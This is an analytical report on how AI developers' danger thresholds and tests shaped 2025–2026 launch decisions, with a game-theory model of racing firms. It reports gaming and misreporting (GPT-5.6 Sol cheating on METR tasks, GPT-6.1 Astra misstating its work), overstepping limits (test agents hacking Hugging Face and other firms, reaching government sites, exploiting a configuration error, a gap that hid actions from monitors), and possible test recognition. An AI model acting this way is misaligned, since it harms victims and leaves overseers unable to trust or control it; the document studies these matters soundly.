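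The specific warning about Astra came from testing the model itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that tests over the previous few days meant the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. By 3 September, when OpenAI released the model, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra met the threshold. The trend had given OpenAI months to expect something like this, but it launched Astra only about four weeks after its first public warning about the model.

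AISI's short tasks are now nearly useless for measuring the best models. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI is building new simulated networks with active defences, which would test the range where the danger threshold may lie.

### METR's time horizons

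OpenAI and Anthropic both have AI research thresholds that concern models taking over the work of building better models. The best-known evidence is METR's version of the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. AISI's figures use an 80% success rate instead.

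The horizon is an average over very uneven abilities, so a model may fail at some tasks shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

While time horizons were short, they could support a judgment that a model posed little risk. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, at two hours and 42 minutes, with a confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that interval is less than a day's work, and METR judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessor.

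By June 2026 this no longer worked. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon two other ways.

| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
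|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | about 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | about 880 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | above 270 hours | not given | – |

The second interval for Sol runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. It is so wide because METR has few long tasks, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of them. METR now warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it didn't regard any of the three values for Sol as a robust measurement.

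It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably reasonable. But the cyber trend had failed a few months earlier, so a trend is weak evidence that a particular model is not a large jump.

Horizons also change when METR changes its methods. When METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. Fixing a modelling mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Neither change is large compared with the spread for Sol, but METR warned in its March report that results were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models approached the limit of the tasks.

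Doubling an AI system's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at every length. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecast that treats every doubling as equal progress could be wrong even if the trend line looks straight.

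METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

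These failures are better evidence about whether models could fully automate research than another long horizon would be. Designing useful experiments is a large part of a researcher's job, so a model that can't do it is unlikely to replace a whole research staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest, and that task length grew more slowly between June and October than forecasts had predicted.

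### Has Anthropic's pace of progress doubled?

Anthropic's other threshold for AI research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which a model could cause without replacing the researchers. On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into whether such a doubling was happening inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

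The estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its interval extends to both sides. METR's own judgement, based on more than the benchmark scores, was that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thought that AI help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

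In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already. He also reports that about six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 or more. A later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, or about 1.9 with Anthropic's newest internal models included. Using only public models, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

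Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also measures progress on well-specified tasks, which Naam thinks exaggerate how useful models are in practice. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats such reports cautiously, and if staff were really getting 12 times as much done, the company would presumably have sped up by more than a factor of two, unless something else was slowing it down.

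Another problem with a threshold based on speed is that nobody can confirm a crossing until the faster pace has lasted a while. Suppose an index normally rises by one point a month, and each model's score has a standard error of two points. If the pace doubles, two models made three months apart will differ by six points on average instead of three. The standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points, so the extra three could easily be chance. After six months the extra is six points, a little over twice the standard error, which is fairly convincing, but by then the developer has made a year's worth of ordinary progress.

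More frequent model releases and better benchmarks would shorten the delay. But METR had many more than two measurements, and after a year it still couldn't say whether the true figure was above or below two.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

METR's judgement tasks can still rule out the complete automation of AI research, and written biology questions can still rule out danger from weak models. These tests can no longer rule out such risks once models start to pass them.

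Only cyber tests have come close to confirming that a model is dangerous. A model that takes over a simulated network has done much of what an attacker would do, and testers can make the simulation more realistic by adding defences. Biologists can't ethically keep making their trials more like an attack, so there will always be a gap between the most realistic trial and a real attack. Estimates of the cyber threshold are therefore likely to improve faster, provided AISI and others can build harder simulations as quickly as models learn to complete them.

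In AI research, the test measures something even closer to the harm, because the developer is measuring its own progress. But a measured doubling of the pace is evidence that the acceleration is already under way. To get a warning beforehand, a developer would have to set a lower policy threshold, such as 1.5 times the normal pace. The lower end of METR's interval is 1.5, so a developer with that threshold would already have strong evidence of having reached it.

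### Who decides what an unclear result means

*Smokey, This is not 'Nam* accuses developers of arguing about definitions once a model has reached a threshold. For example, Anthropic's weapons threshold mentions chemical weapons, but the company says it focuses mainly on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. The essay argues that this ignores part of the company's own threshold. One reader replied that a lack of information isn't what stops most chemical attacks, since attackers also need controlled materials, expensive equipment and practical skill. The author disagreed, and they did not resolve the dispute.

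The reader who examined the Opus 4.6 card had a more specific complaint about a staff survey. With its automated tests saturated, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said no, and five said it probably or definitely could. Anthropic then asked only those five to reconsider, which could lower the count but not raise it. Even if all five had misunderstood the question, interviewing all 16 would have been fairer.

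Another reader defended developers against the general charge, arguing that AI progress has been gradual and uneven, so a model can do extremely well on benchmarks long before it is dangerous, and there may never be a clear moment when it crosses a threshold. The biology trial supports this, since models that did very well on written tests made little measurable difference in the laboratory. A developer may therefore be right when it declines to call its model dangerous because of a benchmark score.

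But this makes it more important to settle in advance what an unclear result will mean. If Anthropic acts on the central estimate of its pace of progress, 1.9, it will conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold of two. If it acts on the top of the interval, 2.8, it must behave as if it has. If it waits until the bottom of the interval reaches two, its progress may run at double speed for a long time before it responds.

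Acting because a dangerous capability "cannot be ruled out" means treating the model as if its ability were at the top of the estimated interval. OpenAI did this for biology, but METR did not do it for Sol, whose interval reached 40 hours even when cheating counted as failure. Neither choice is absurd, but they lead to very different decisions from evidence of the same quality.

Which end of the interval a developer acts on also affects whether it wants better tests. A developer that acts on the top can often launch sooner by narrowing the interval, so it has a reason to pay for larger trials and harder tasks. A developer that waits for the bottom to cross the threshold can keep launching while its tests are imprecise, so it has less reason to improve them.

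## What developers have done when a test or an incident signalled danger

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether the model had reached the company's weapons threshold. It launched the model with the safeguards its policy required above that threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include programs called classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) has since described its response to such unclear results as precautionary, and considers the cost of ASL-3 to the company reasonable.

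In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching its "High" threshold for biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had those safeguards in place for the release, although it had no definitive evidence that the model needed them.

Both companies went ahead with their launches but changed the conditions in response to the warnings. Both added similar protections within about two months, so neither gave the other much of an advantage.

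Anthropic had also changed its security standard about a week before having to meet it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows that until 14 May 2025, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover were highly sophisticated employees working under a state's control. The amended standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's reason was that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, who were more likely to get one through a general method of defeating its refusals than through theft. That is plausible, but a company will rarely fail to meet a standard if it can amend the standard days before it applies.

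### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this wording. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such promise.

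Anthropic's main reason was the danger of pausing alone while less careful developers carried on. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Later models also needed some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

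Another reason was that Anthropic's test results were too unclear to persuade other companies and governments to act, which it had hoped would happen when a model reached a threshold. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, but a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking everyone else to stop. Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had expected.

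*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports a further argument for the change, which is that it might make Anthropic more honest about what its models can do. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

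Williams and Freund still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation and might have brought in regulators. Anthropic won't face the same reaction if it admits to an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then defends the launch. They also worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and they argue that if the real problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The new reports don't fully make up for the loss of the pledge, since Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

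Their overall view of the policy became more favourable as they studied it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Others distrusted the policy for the same reason. In the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, one commenter quotes a critic who would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy.

The revision also removed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had asked staff about this ability earlier that month in a survey on Claude Opus 4.6. For any model past that threshold, the old policy required an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

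Anthropic may be right that replacing junior researchers isn't dangerous in itself. But it dropped the threshold when its staff disagreed about whether a model had reached it, which is when a written threshold is most useful. It had made similar changes before. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint" for further tests, because it had decided that the original level of ability didn't require ASL-3. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its models and the thresholds, because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise number.

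### If a rival launches first

Anthropic's old pledge always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace it back to the 2023 policy, where it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make the case to the US government for regulation.

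The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing the requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the clause that let the company relax its strict safeguards if rivals were careless. Under the new version, the company starts with more modest safeguards and promises to do more in three situations.

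| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | It will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | It will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
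| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to roughly double the pace of research by large, top-tier teams, so the promises to delay don't cover a model that is dangerous only in biology or hacking.

The table also leaves out what may be the most likely situation. Suppose three companies have highly capable models. With a few more months' work, Anthropic and one rival could each show that their models are safe enough, but the third company doesn't try. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it isn't alone in the lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic would still have to explain its decision in a Risk Report.

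The new wording also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing. Under the old policy, its strict safeguards stayed in place. Now it promises to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about them, so without that evidence it is free to go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, still has the appendix on competitors.

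Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause when the time came. Relying on the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own launch added little risk even when it added a lot. They prefer a company that admits it won't pause alone. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also means that the promise would probably have failed in the situation it was written for.

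### Claude Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 had no threshold for cyberattacks either. The old policy had kept cyber operations under "active assessment" without making them a formal category, and the new one dropped them. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic may have thought cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Less than two months later, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. This was one of the more restrictive launch decisions of the period, and it didn't depend on a written threshold. The results were alarming enough to prompt the restriction, and a limited release still had an obvious use.

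The limit on access could give defenders only a little extra time. By May, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI had treated its new models as "High" in cybersecurity since February and had strengthened its protections against misuse with each launch. The defenders' actual head start depended on how well those protections worked, which Anthropic couldn't control.

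### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's announcement to 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It resumed some of this work fairly quickly under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It delayed the largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, more than five weeks after the announcement.

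OpenAI said the burden on its research and the resulting delay were great. Part of the burden is permanent, because its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

The breach showed that OpenAI had set the trigger for its strictest internal rules too high. Its framework required the fullest safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had not placed any model at that level at the time, but a serious accident could still happen without one. The company concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and didn't cover every run with access to tools.

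Other companies soon found breaches of their own. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to launch

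On 7 August, while still dealing with the breach, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring Astra's actions wherever the model worked as an agent.

The framework required these safeguards during development, but OpenAI could apply them only once it had noticed the capability. By then, it had already been using Astra internally. A rule that takes effect when a test finds a Critical model can't protect anyone during the weeks or months before the test.

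On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. It launched Astra two days later. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and it held back some abilities at launch. A small group of testers would get Astra's help with advanced cybersecurity work first, followed by a wider group of defenders. For ordinary users, Astra refused more requests, and monitors could interrupt a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI expected these restrictions to block some legitimate work too.

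OpenAI based its confidence largely on further tests. In one set of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the rest. OpenAI had also used the Hugging Face breach to design a test with very hard or impossible tasks, in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the simulated runs, while Astra did so in none.

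The capability tests delayed the launch and narrowed access, and the safeguard and behaviour tests then gave OpenAI grounds to go ahead. The company used its information well if those later tests were accurate, but if Astra behaved better because it recognised the test, the result was a false pass, which makes a risky launch more likely.

### A second pause and a cancelled model

In late September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), says the pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

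OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, at most about ten days after it had stopped.

Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found other weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches.

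During this second pause, OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers running internal tests had found it less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

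The Associated Press called this a delay. The Wall Street Journal reported more specifically that OpenAI had abandoned the release and was concentrating on the safety of later, more capable models.

OpenAI launched the model that had crossed its highest capability threshold and cancelled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. This makes some sense, because a company can limit who uses a model's hacking skills, but a model that misleads its users or ignores the limits of its task affects every user. The behaviour tests were also easier to interpret, since they could show that Astra was worse than the model before it without anyone knowing where the danger threshold was.

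OpenAI also probably gave up little by cancelling. It already had Astra on the market, and a model that lies about its work would have annoyed customers even if it never did anything dangerous. The same failure in the first Astra, which was a large advance on Sol, would have been a harder test of the company's caution.

OpenAI gave up a launch while Anthropic, a close rival, kept releasing new models that autumn, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among several industry leaders then calling for a slowdown, and the news broke the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. OpenAI had less to lose by holding back than it would have had a year earlier, and another incident would have hurt it more.

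### Anthropic slows down in November

On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

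Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic will continue smaller experiments. It has also put off the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. The company is moving well over 100 people to safety and security work and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. The wait addresses the risk of AI speeding up its own development, which METR had studied at Anthropic earlier that month.

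Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to any incident. He explained it more by the general speed of progress. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to slow down so their work on preventing harm could catch up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected stopping altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

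The delay counts against the strongest criticism of the February revision, which was that Anthropic would never hold back without its pledge. Amodei called six weeks significant given the competition, and the company had been publicly traded for only 11 days. But Anthropic can end the delay at any time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

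Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices by competing with them, in a "race to the top". Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this also draws them into a race to superintelligence, which isn't worth it if even the safest company's practices are far from adequate. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

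### Whether tests or incidents moved developers further

The responses fall into five kinds: more safeguards, narrower access, delay, cancellation and a changed policy threshold.

| Decision | What prompted it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Unclear biology tests | More safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Unclear biology tests | More safeguards |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Unclear tests, competition, slow governments | Changed policy threshold, no pledge to pause |
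| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber ability | Narrower access |
| OpenAI's training, July and August 2026 | Hugging Face breach, then Astra's test results | Delay of two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Cyber tests | Some delay, more safeguards, narrower access |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Agents exceeding their limits | Delay of up to about ten days |
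| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests | Cancellation |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Speed of progress | Delay of at least six weeks |

The most drastic decision about any single model, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, followed tests. In other cases, tests mostly changed the terms of a model's launch. The two incidents briefly stopped a much wider range of work, including training runs for models that had not failed any test.

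OpenAI named both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down in August, and their effects are hard to separate. The two-week pause followed the breach, but the largest run was still on hold after the Astra results arrived, and either could have been the reason.

The incidents probably mattered more overall, because they also changed what the tests were for. After the breach, OpenAI demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and built a new test from what its agents had done. A month later it cancelled a model that had gone beyond its authority, the same general kind of misbehaviour. Researchers might have raised the same concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra in June, but it is much less certain that the company would have given up an October launch over them.

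Incidents also persuaded people whom test results had not. In February, Anthropic admitted that its unclear test results hadn't created much agreement about the risks. By the end of September, after breaches at four companies over the summer, the heads of several AI companies were asking for a slowdown and the White House had arranged an accord on safety. No test result had led to a comparable response, although the breaches weren't the only thing that had changed.

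Waiting for incidents would be a mistake. The breaches of 2026 were serious for the companies whose systems were attacked, but they were small compared with the harms that the thresholds describe. A developer can have a minor hacking accident before a major one, but the first clear sign that a model can help someone release a dangerous virus might be the release itself. If developers respond to biology tests by adding safeguards and respond strongly only to accidents, they may get no useful warning in the field where an accident would be worst.

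### The launches nobody can observe

To measure the effect of a test, we would need to know what the developer would have done without it. We come closest to knowing this for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had planned a launch date before it decided against launching the model. The tests very likely stopped that launch, but they don't show that the launch would have been risky in the sense used here, since a model can be dishonest and pushy without being likely to cause severe harm.

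The tests of Astra may have prevented a more dangerous launch or brought the launch forward. Without the cyber tests, OpenAI might have released Astra in August with the safeguards it used for Sol. But without the behaviour tests, whose results were reassuring, it might have waited until October or later.

Companies also choose which decisions to announce. Developers have a reason to publicise a delay, because it makes them look careful. They have much less reason to disclose that they launched early because of a good test result, or that they ignored a bad one. Most of the frameworks that METR compared include conditions for halting a deployment, but nearly all the detailed accounts of such decisions come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

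The comparison between tests and incidents has a similar bias. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion itself, so it would have known about it even if OpenAI had said nothing. But a company can keep a worrying test result and its response private.

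## What competing developers do when they know where the danger lies

In a formal model, an economist can easily change one fact about the danger and work out how rival firms would respond. Nobody can do the same with real events, for example by rerunning the autumn of 2026 with different test results to see whether OpenAI would still have launched Astra. But the model's answer depends on its assumptions, and models published in 2026 differ on whether a greater danger makes rivals more careful.

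In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that know the exact danger threshold would stay below it out of self-interest, without a government making them.

### Two firms and a rising threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm. The danger threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call the safety threshold, rises at a constant speed *g* as safety research and institutions improve. If *g* is 1/2, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

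There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard* is the rate at which disaster arrives, and it never falls as the frontier moves further above the threshold. If the firms pause, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up with the frontier, because existing systems remain in use.

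A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits at the rate

*e*<sup>*αA* − *βB*</sup>

Here *α* measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and *β* measures how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms profit when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r* and ignore harm to others.

The hazard can change as the frontier moves further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever, starting from the threshold, worth the same as it is under the real hazard. If the real hazard is constant above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

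### When firms race and when they pace

Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the threshold. If both slow from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)*α* in profit growth because its own progress slows, but regains (1 − *g*)*β* because its rival slows too. Pacing together therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in profit growth. A firm that paces while its rival keeps racing loses the full (1 − *g*)*α*. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two costs are the cutoffs for the effective hazard.

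| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not a rule of always racing |

"Can last" means that neither firm could do better by changing its own plan while the other firm kept to its plan.

For example, let *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 1/2, which Fudenberg and Koh use in one of their illustrations with a discount rate of 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. If the model's unit of time is a year, pacing forever is worth 0.4 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing forever is worth 1/(2 + *h*) times that profit, where *h* is the effective hazard.

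| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.4 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.4 | Pacing |

The "low" hazard in the first row is high by ordinary standards. If it is constant, racing firms have a 33% chance of disaster in the first year, and since they never stop, disaster is eventually certain. They accept this for about 4% more profit in present value. They are also extremely impatient, since at a discount rate of 3, a dollar of profit next year is worth only five cents today. The numbers illustrate how the model works, but they aren't estimates for real firms.

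At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, yet they may still race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which one firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then paces too, both are permanently safe. But if the rival will race regardless, the leader gains only a short period of safety by pacing and loses its lead. Its payoff is then 0.3396 from pacing and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races.

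Above the upper cutoff, even that short period of safety is worth more than the lead, so a leader would slow down even if its rival never did. Slowing down reduces the danger only if the firm is ahead, because a racing rival that is level with it would keep advancing the frontier.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs if the hazard above the threshold is constant. In the example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers them from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Two firms facing a hazard of 0.45 could previously only race, but now they can't sustain a rule of always racing. Safety progress makes firms more willing to slow down in this model because pacing sacrifices less growth, whereas in Trager's model competition can wipe out the benefit of a safety breakthrough.

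### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. This matters in the middle region, where a firm paces because it expects its rival to respond if it speeds up. One arrangement that works is for both firms to pace until either speeds up, and then to race forever.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can keep a new system inside the company for a fixed time, *L*, before deploying it. During this lag the system earns nothing and creates no danger, and the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it can't catch up, because both firms are now at full speed. In the example, a lag of half a year gives a lead of 0.25, which permanently raises the cheating firm's profits 28% above what they would be if the firms were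 level.

This reward grows with the lag, and once the lag passes some limit, the reward outweighs the danger of the race that follows. The limits below come from putting the example's numbers into Fudenberg and Koh's formula, assuming a constant hazard.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last (years) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
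| 1 or more | No limit |

Firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater, because a firm that cheats is more likely to be ruined by the race it starts. At a hazard of 1 or more, each firm is willing to pace itself regardless of what it learns about its rival. These limits depend on the same unrealistic discount rate, so they aren't estimates of how many months a real company could safely hide a model.

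Knowing the threshold is therefore not enough to prevent a race in the middle region. Two firms could agree on where the danger begins and how severe it is, and still race because neither would find out in time that the other had sped up. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay in finding out.

With a lag, racing together can also last at any hazard, even one above the upper cutoff. Here Fudenberg and Koh apply a weaker test of what can last, which considers only firms that start at the same level, where neither firm can lower the frontier alone.

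### What learning about the hazard would change

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard from the start, so the model doesn't directly show what new research would do. Comparing firms that know different things gives some indirect evidence of the effect of new research.

Suppose both firms believe the hazard is 0.9 and are pacing. Research then shows it is only 0.4. Pacing can no longer last, so they race, and the chance of disaster in the next year rises from zero to 33%. The research was correct and slightly raised both firms' expected profits, but it also exposed everyone else to a danger the firms had been avoiding.

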